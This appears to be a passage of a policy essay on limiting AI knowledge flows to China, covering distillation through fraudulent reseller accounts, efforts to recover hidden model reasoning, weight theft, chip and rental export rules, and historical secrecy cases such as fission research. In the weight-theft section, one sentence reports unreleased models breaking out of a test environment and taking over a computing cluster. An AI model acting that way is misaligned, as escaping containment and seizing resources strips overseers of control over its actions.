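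For now, a benefit from copying of one to six months is easier to defend than "half the gap". The benefit is probably larger for programming, where MiniMax and Alibaba concentrated their campaigns, because a laboratory can test the copied code by running it.

### Cutting off access, and who pays

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese laboratories get around this through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Closing such accounts also cuts off the customers who only wanted to use Claude.

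American companies also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover this reasoning 54 percent of the time and now recover it less than 1 percent of the time. Anthropic has early evidence that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that applies to messages, a 90 percent cut would still leave 18 million out of 180 million, more than the total Anthropic called "industrial-scale" in February.

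Hidden reasoning can leak in other ways. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. When a model edits files on a customer's computer, the customer has to see what it does, even if its reasoning is hidden.

Outside researchers also lose out when companies guard against distillation. Lambert recalls that prominent early research on reasoning models used the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini, which Google then hid, probably for fear of distillation. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often exploited these routes. It also charges for some requests that the model refuses, so a researcher whose honest experiment looks suspicious may pay without getting an answer.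 According to the Hindustan Times, the new measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

Companies could catch more distillation campaigns by sharing what they know, since a distiller can spread its requests over several providers. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. CNAS finds that privacy promises limit such sharing. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their requests with the companies whose models they use. A hospital or law firm may have chosen the service for that reason, so weakening the promise would affect many people who have never distilled a model.

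The effect of a law against distillation also depends on how it defines the term. Companies have long forbidden customers to train competing models on their outputs, but Lambert knows of no action against small developers who did. Olmo 3, an American open model, relied partly on distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates authorised from adversarial distillation, and CNAS limits adversarial distillation to unauthorised access at scale that benefits a foreign adversary. Most American academics would fall outside a law that used CNAS's definition, but not one that banned training on another company's outputs.

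Cutting China off could also be a strategic mistake. Zhang justified his ban by arguing that imitation keeps Chinese laboratories in second place, so effective American defences might push them to do more original work. But that could take years, and they would first lose a cheap source of training data. There is a strong case for stopping large networks of false accounts even if distillation saves Chinese laboratories only a month or two, because doing so barely affects honest users. Delaying them by a month or two would hardly justify hiding useful information from every customer.

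### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copies the weights doesn't need these methods. The thief can see the full probabilities and the reasoning that an API conceals, and the company can't cut off access. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable hard drive.

The Californian method lets a laboratory do one and a half times as much with its chips. By the rule above, publishing it gains a Chinese laboratory just under two months if American laboratories don't use it. Stealing a new model would gain the laboratory the whole lead of about seven months, as would the model's publication, or nine months if the theft happened before release. A thief who also copied the training code would get years of unpublished methods at once.

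The advantage from stealing one model would not last. At the recent pace, Chinese models would match the stolen model within about seven months, and the thief would still need chips to run or improve it. But the thief might be able to steal the next model too.

The best-known court case, that of the Google engineer Linwei Ding described earlier, concerns secrets other than weights. The jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. American law defines economic espionage as taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, so prosecutors don't have to show that the government gained anything. The verdict establishes that an insider at a leading company took valuable AI secrets, but not that the secrets improved any Chinese model.

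There are other reasons to doubt that laboratories are secure. IFP notes that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. This suggests that the company's internal barriers were weaker than it believed, though it doesn't prove that a foreign spy could copy the weights. IFP wants the Department of War, intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

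Laboratories should protect their weights and training code before they withhold papers. Tighter security costs money and slows down their own staff, but it takes nothing away from students, customers or readers, and it gives Beijing no reason to restrict what Chinese researchers publish. A company's best model is also a more valuable secret than its papers, so it makes little sense to delay the papers for fear of China while hundreds of employees can copy the model.

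## Chips and rented computing power

Anyone who steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. The United States has restricted China's access to the best chips for four years, so there is now some evidence of what the restrictions achieve.

### Why goods are easier to withhold than ideas

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. According to 80,000 Hours, only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need a type of very fast memory, which American rules have barred from China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year.

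Officials can also count chips. They can license 50,000 of them, ask where they went and send someone to check. Counting copies of a paper would do little, because further copies hardly matter once one has reached Hangzhou.

Buyers also have to keep buying chips, because a chip from 2022 loses value as rivals install better ones, whereas a training method learned in 2022 still works. According to a Hudson Institute analysis, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

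Some restricted chips still reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 (the H100, a leading Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit). In December 2025, an American officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's servers. According to the indictment, the company had sent the servers to China and showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that only eight such officers worked worldwide last year.

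But governments can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

### What an idea is worth without chips

Some ideas save compute, and others are useful only to people who have a lot of it. The Californian method, which saves a third of the compute, helps a laboratory of any size. It gives a laboratory with 16,000 chips the equivalent of 8,000 more, and one with 1,000 chips the equivalent of 500 more.

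If a new method improves only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, Chinese engineers would gain nothing from it yet, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25. With fewer chips, they would also be slower to find out which published ideas work. If each test takes 100 chips for a week, a laboratory with 1,600 spare chips can test 16 ideas a week, while one with 100 can test only one.

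### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, so officials lowered the limits a year later. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the 2023 rules also covered overseas companies with headquarters in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid the limits by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Chipmakers again designed chips that stayed just inside the rules, such as Nvidia's H20, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted over a million that were shipped legally.

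The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered model weights, would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the most restricted. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule included a quota for individual countries equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and Reuters links that to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they couldn't buy.

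### The H200 licences

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which is advanced but not its best, in return for a 25 percent fee to the government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) published a rule under which officials would decide licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming they should refuse. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

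TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Officials also capped shipments to China. A company that had supplied 100,000 of a chip to American customers could send at most 50,000 there, according to 3DTested.

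Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the government approved 879,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's 20 million. The approved chips would have increased China's total by about a third.

Few of the approved chips arrived. Companies had delivered none by May, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing was partly responsible, because it had told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying to protect its own chip industry.

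The licences also didn't fully control who got the chips. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October, even though the university was on an American export blacklist.

### The November rule on renting

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries. BIS had advised that selling computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They brought their training data in suitcases holding 15 hard drives each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the trained model.

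Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 per chip, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which is close to the figure of 750 H100s or H200s that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The engineers' 300 servers, at the usual eight chips each, would have exceeded the limit three times over.

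The limit is low for frontier training. If 750 H100s ran at a third of their peak speed, they would need about two and a half years to do the 2 × 10^25 operations of the largest Chinese training runs. They could still fine-tune existing models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

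Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between linked data centres, because BIS counts them as one. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting chips it already owns to Chinese customers on this scale. Those that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers training or supplying models for Chinese customers.

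Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt. The exemption may be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance, which rent chips in Malaysia, build advanced models as well as running commercial services.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks companies there are more likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month which chips they shipped and how many. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers (National Law Review, 2026).

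BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and that Congress has not passed one. BIS now also claims that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies already needed licences, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

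China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But days later Beijing extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals to the United States. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Beijing can therefore make chip controls expensive for Americans, though it has chosen not to for now.

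### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Chinese companies appear to be short of chips. They asked for millions of H200s, rented computing power in Malaysia and Norway, and this year bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, to run AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly half of China's AI compute comes from renting (about 24 percent) and smuggling (about 22 percent), routes that Washington is now trying to close. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have also said they worry about chips.

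It is harder to show that the shortage delays their models. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, which shows that it lacked chips to serve customers, but not necessarily to train the model. Zhipu's alleged delays would be more direct evidence, but nobody has confirmed them. The lag behind American models has also stayed at around seven months on average since 2023, although it might have shrunk without the controls.

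The February deadline allows a better test. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that rent a lot of computing power abroad with those that own their chips, to see whether the renters start releasing models later or training them with less compute. ByteDance would be a good case because it rents heavily. Its founder also banned distillation, so American defences against distillation should affect it less than they affect Alibaba.

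The main evidence that controls have helped Chinese chipmakers is their growing market share, but market share can grow without any increase in output. AgentScout (2026) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which cites a projection that domestic chips will supply 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, up from about 10 percent in 2023. If Chinese companies make 10 of every 100 chips sold, and controls then block 80 of the foreign chips, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent even if Chinese companies still make only 10.

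Huawei's output still looks small. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that the company will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the United States' total of about 6.9 million. Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so growth in this output alone is weak evidence that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. To test that, researchers would need to compare that growth with growth in the output of chips the United States never restricted.

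Like Chan, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the efficiency methods that Chinese laboratories publish to their shortage of chips. If that link is real, Chinese laboratories with fewer chips than ByteDance should produce more such methods than it does, after adjusting for size. A comparison with American laboratories would be less useful because they keep much of their efficiency work secret.

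### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers to fund better designs and help find faults. Washington could also later threaten to cut off the supply of Nvidia chips. American officials made a similar case for the H200, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

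80,000 Hours replies that the argument suits Nvidia's business, and that American companies would buy the chips that don't go to China. Amazon, for example, says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. The H200 episode also weakens the argument. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, which shows that a government that wants its own chip industry can refuse to become dependent on American chips.

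Renting fits the dependence argument better than selling. Chinese engineers who rent Nvidia chips abroad still write software for them. The owner can also end the service, whereas nobody can take back a chip sold to Shanghai. The November rule uses that power, but it also gives Chinese companies a strong reason never to depend on rented American chips again.

### What this means for papers

The rule of thumb from the previous section, 3.25 months for each doubling of the American compute advantage, allows a comparison of chips with ideas. The table shows how much each change would help or delay Chinese laboratories if American ones stayed the same. For the end of 2027, it uses the Institute for Progress's forecast that rented data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute.

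| Change | Effect on Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|
| Renting ends at its 2026 level (24% of compute) | 1.3 months behind |
| Renting and smuggling both end (46%) | 2.9 months behind |
| Renting ends at the level forecast for the end of 2027 (about a third) | 1.9 months behind |
| They learn a method that saves a third of compute | 1.9 months ahead |
| They learn a method that saves 5% | about a week ahead |

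These figures are rough, and renting may matter more than the table suggests. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting could be raising China's compute by over 60 percent, while the 24 percent share implies an increase of about 32 percent.

Publishing the Californian method could therefore make up for nearly all the computing power that Chinese laboratories would lose to the rule on renting by the end of 2027. American laboratories would gain as much, so this matters mainly to those who worry about China reaching a particular ability rather than about the gap between the two countries. A company with that worry has good reason to think hard before publishing a method that saves an unusually large amount of compute.

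Few papers save a third of the computing power. Ten papers that each saved 5 percent would be worth about two and a half months, but only if Chinese laboratories couldn't find the ideas themselves. Those laboratories have more reason than anyone to look for them, and DeepSeek found and published one such idea, GRPO. To withhold ten such papers, Americans would have to stop publishing much of the ordinary research that their own universities use. They would gain even less by withholding methods that need more chips than Chinese laboratories have, at least while the chip controls hold.

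## When states kept knowledge from rivals

Scientists and governments have often tried to keep valuable knowledge from rivals, and historians can now compare what each side knew.

### Physicists try to hide fission

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wondered whether a neutron could break up an atomic nucleus and release more neutrons, which would break up more nuclei. He feared that someone would use this chain reaction to build a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work and found scientific secrecy alien.

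The question became urgent after chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. If each split, or fission, releases n neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them cause another fission, the reaction keeps itself going when

n × f ≥ 1

In early 1939 only two teams were measuring n. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris, and the other, at Columbia University in New York, included Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then telegraphed Paris to propose that journals accept papers as usual, so that authors got credit for being first, but postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Prominent British physicists and a team in Washington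 agreed to cooperate.

Joliot refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also doubted that every laboratory would keep quiet, and they feared losing credit and funding to those that didn't. An American press release had already wrongly claimed that the Washington team made the French group's discovery first. The Columbia physicists gave up on secrecy, and their papers came out two weeks late.

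On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. To sustain one, 40 percent of neutrons must cause another fission, but at 3.5 neutrons per fission only 29 percent would have to. After reading the paper, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Soviet physicists may have done so too. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its study of Szilard, blames the publication for several countries' nuclear weapons programmes.

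### The figure Germany got wrong

Secrecy worked better a year later, for a narrower finding. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

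In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the same quantity in Heidelberg and got more than twice Fermi's value. His graphite, a form of carbon, probably contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons. German scientists gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Two of Joliot's colleagues who had escaped to Cambridge made a similar error, but unlike Bothe, the British could eventually check their result against Fermi's.

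Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. However, some later historians argue that German officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make, and MIRI concludes that the German project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Keeping the figure secret probably delayed the Germans, but nobody can show that it stopped them from building a bomb.

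Secrecy did the Americans little harm. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee withheld the sensitive ones, circulated them among a limited number of physicists, and planned to publish them later with their original dates. The government played no part. Secrecy was hardest on young physicists, who needed publications to make a name. Anderson held back his doctoral thesis, and Szilard had proposed extra pay for people in that position.

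The arrangement still depended on authors recognising which results were dangerous. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Weeks later, two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of the first step of that process, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

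### The gap in the journals

The silence was easy to notice. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American science, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. Flyorov's story comes from a popular account, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913").

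Moscow had other clues besides Flyorov's letter. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) had already urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing research published mostly abroad. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union probably first learned of the bomb projects from sources in Britain. One spy there, John Cairncross, was secretary to the minister whose committee supervised the British work.

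Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a bomb was being attempted, but not that carbon worked as a moderator, which Soviet scientists at first overlooked too. A publisher who wants to hide one result is therefore better off continuing to print the others.

### Spies, and a law that shut out an ally

The United States revealed the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible, when it used one. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the main laboratories and the basic physics of the weapons. A Soviet edition soon followed. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data quotes an American analyst, Arnold Kramish, who concluded that Soviet readers had studied the text closely. They had certainly noticed a remark, which the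 Americans had hoped they would miss, about a fault that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors.

Officials tried harder to hide implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until a chain reaction starts. University of Pennsylvania physicists who had not worked on the bomb wrote a book explaining the physics behind the Smyth Report. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and they were persuaded to leave out implosion, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly.

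Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, described the design of the American atomic bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945 and confessed in 1950. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the stolen documents helped Soviet engineers build an exact copy of the American device. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

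American experts had expected the earliest Soviet bomb in 1953, as Houghton shows in a dissertation on atomic intelligence. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the 1949 test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before 1953. The forecasters had evidently also underestimated Soviet science. A RAND report described by TIME found that the Soviet Union was far from starting from scratch in 1945. Gordin notes more generally in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date. Anyone who withholds knowledge today must similarly guess how long the rival will need.

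Meanwhile, Congress had cut off Britain, an ally. British scientists had helped build the bomb under a wartime agreement to share the work, but most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the government from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country. Britain decided to build its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained full cooperation only in 1958. Fuchs had given the implosion design to the Soviet Union before Congress passed the law, so the law withheld information from Britain that the Soviets already had. His arrest then made Americans more reluctant to share with Britain.

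### The boycott of German and Austrian science

In the first years after the First World War, Allied scientists excluded their German and Austrian colleagues from most international conferences, mainly to punish them. One grievance was a 1914 manifesto in which 93 German intellectuals defended their army's conduct in Belgium, including the killing of civilians. The Allies ended the boycott in 1926.

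Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how this loss of contact affected science. They first looked at the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on arriving journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100.

After 1914, the share of references to recent enemy research also fell, by about 85 percent relative to references to research from home. This is more likely because scientists hadn't seen the new papers than because they refused to cite enemies on principle, since citations of older enemy papers did not drop in the same way.

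The study then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. It compared those in fields that had relied on the enemy's best papers with those in fields that had relied on their own country's. American biochemists, for instance, had depended heavily on Germany, and American biologists hardly at all. The estimated effect on a scientist's yearly output, in standard deviations, was

change ≈ −1.73 × r

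where r is the share of a field's pre-war citations that went to enemy papers in the top 1 percent by later citations. If r was 10 percent, output fell by 0.17 standard deviations relative to a field that relied on top research from home. American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had kept pace with the biologists. When Iaria and colleagues used the top 3 percent of papers instead, the coefficient was less than half as large, so a small number of papers seem to have mattered most.

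The war could have reduced output for other reasons. The results held when the researchers allowed for deaths and fighting in each country and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. But the estimates cover the whole period after 1914, so they can't separate the boycott from the war. Scientists who had relied on their allies' research also published less, though the drop was not statistically significant. In the main test for top papers, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

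The study pools both camps, so it doesn't show which lost more. According to the LSE's summary, the boycott harmed scientists everywhere, not only those it targeted. Someone who wants to withhold only the few best AI papers can't assume this will do little harm, because those may be the papers other scientists need most. During the boycott, however, knowledge stopped flowing in both directions, whereas withholding American AI papers wouldn't by itself cut off access to Chinese ones.

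### Secret patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. A recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough, and inventors could not appeal. From 1941, disclosure could mean two years in prison. During the war the office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one application in 25, covering subjects including radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and fuel refining.

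Officials lifted most of the secrecy orders together on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this difference to test whether longer secrecy led to fewer citations by later patents. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year.

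Secrecy during the Second World War reduced later invention that built on the patents of companies outside the US government's wartime research programme. These companies' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer, after allowing for the ordinary difference between the years. The difference faded among citing patents filed much later, so the inventions weren't forgotten for good. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

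Companies that received many secrecy orders also became less likely to patent in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small companies without government contracts. At the chemical company Du Pont, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the product catalogues of 1944 and 1946.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for government research contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to discuss secret inventions with trusted partners. If so, sharing a result within a vetted group may prevent much of the harm from secrecy, as it did for Breit's physicists. But the group would have to include the people who could build on the result, and in AI many of them work at universities or start-ups.

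To find out whether the orders worked, Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. That is good evidence that the public did not learn the secrets, but it doesn't show what the German or Soviet governments knew. In 1944 the American engineer Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a proximity fuse, which sets off a shell near its target, and no patent rule would have stopped him.

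The government still issues secrecy orders, but rarely. Between 2005 and 2015 there were 1,171 for 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States also tried to keep a scientist from a rival. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the American air force on rockets. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and then restricted his movements for five years. They let him go in 1955, while Washington was negotiating with Beijing over American prisoners.

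Officials had kept him long enough for his classified knowledge to become outdated. But China had few people who understood how to organise a missile programme, and he knew how to choose problems and train engineers. In 1956 he became head of China's new missile research institute. China launched its first home-built missile in 1960 and fired one with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

China would probably have built missiles without Qian Xuesen, though later. Its first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet specialists supplied examples and blueprints until Moscow withdrew the specialists in 1960. But the United States certainly lost one of its best rocket scientists. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had opposed Qian's departure, later called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

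The accusation led a scientist who had been working for the United States to work for China instead. This is the part of the story closest to AI, since many researchers at American laboratories grew up in China and most of them stay. Detaining a researcher for five years would also delay a rival's AI work more than it delayed China's missiles, because AI methods go out of date faster. Skill in choosing experiments and running a laboratory would last longer than knowledge of particular methods.

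### Satellites and space

In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some of those rockets failed, engineers from two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate, and Congress feared that their help had also improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999 it treated commercial satellites as munitions. Companies then needed a State Department licence to export satellites or their parts, and Europeans could no longer launch a satellite with American parts on a Chinese rocket without American permission.

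By industry estimates, the American share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from over 60 percent in the late 1990s to around 40 percent in the mid-2000s. The export rules were probably only part of the cause. Demand collapsed when the telecoms boom ended, and European makers were improving anyway. But a French company began to advertise satellites without American parts, and China launched several of them. In 2014 the US government loosened the rules for most commercial satellites, though not for China.

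The controls denied Chinese rockets most Western customers but did little to stop China's own space programme, which had begun work on human spaceflight in 1992 and sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. The Wolf Amendment of 2011 barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval. China launched its first small space laboratory that year and completed a permanent station in 2022. Both projects began before the amendment, so it can't have caused them, but it evidently didn't stop them.

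The amendment also made it harder for American scientists to study Chinese discoveries. In 2020 a Chinese spacecraft brought back volcanic rock much younger than the Apollo samples. American universities obtained samples of it only in 2025, after NASA had gone through the approval process required for its researchers to apply.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

Secrecy worked best for the graphite figure. It was a single number, few people knew it, and the Germans weren't looking for it because they thought they already had the answer. The Americans also had to keep it secret only until the war ended. In the other cases, rivals usually knew what they wanted and found other sources or worked out their own solutions.

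An AI laboratory could have a similar secret if it discovered, for example, that a training method everyone else had abandoned works well at a much larger scale. Chinese laboratories, with less computing power, might not repeat the experiment for some time. But Bothe's mistake lasted because so few people could check it. Many companies and universities in both countries now work on the same AI methods and publish results, so any of them could correct such an error. Secrecy would also be difficult among so many groups, since even two teams failed to keep a secret in 1939.

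Implosion was just as narrow a secret, but Soviet officials knew to look for it and had people inside the project. AI companies face the same danger. An employee can copy a training method more easily than Fuchs could copy a bomb design, and a Chinese laboratory with enough chips could use it without first building anything like a plutonium factory.

Wartime patents are a different kind of exception, because the U.S. government kept thousands of inventions secret for years. It could do this because the country was at war and inventors had to submit their applications to one office before they were published. AI researchers can put a paper online without asking anyone. The government could require American researchers to submit their papers to a similar office first, but that office would have no power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that made the same discovery.

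Satellites are more like chips than papers, since satellites and chips are goods that officials can license. But European companies could replace the American satellite parts, whereas no other company can yet match ASML's best chipmaking machines.

The bomb also shows how much a rival learns from seeing that something works. AI companies reveal this whenever they sell a new model, even if they publish nothing about it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and described its own training method. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek used its models' outputs, which may have helped, but DeepSeek also knew by then that the approach was a good use of its chips.

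## When rivals exchanged science

Governments have also shared science with rivals on purpose. One of the most successful cases is research on controlled fusion, which means getting energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Like work on the atomic bomb, it began in secret. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes a 1951 Soviet reactor design that could have made about 8 kilograms of uranium-233 a day, roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regards as enough for one bomb. The prospect of bomb material persuaded the Soviet government to pay for the research. The Soviet and American governments also hurried because Argentina's president, Juan Perón, falsely announced in March 1951 that his country had achieved fusion.

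### From Harwell to Moscow

By the mid-1950s the Soviet fusion programme was stuck. Its plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens, rarely got above 30 electronvolts, or about 350,000 degrees. A power station would need over 100 million degrees.

In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, travelled to Britain with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the main British atomic research centre. Kurchatov published the lecture as *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge* (1956). He described years of secret experiments and admitted that his colleagues could not explain some of the results. *60 years ago*, an account by ITER, the international fusion project in France, notes that he revealed little the British didn't know, since they had tried much the same things.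 But the lecture challenged Western governments to be as open.

The United States and Britain were slow to release their own research. Some American officials suspected that the lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. An MP asked in the House of Commons whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, 1956). Two weeks later, the minister R. A. Butler replied to a similar question that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard, 1956).

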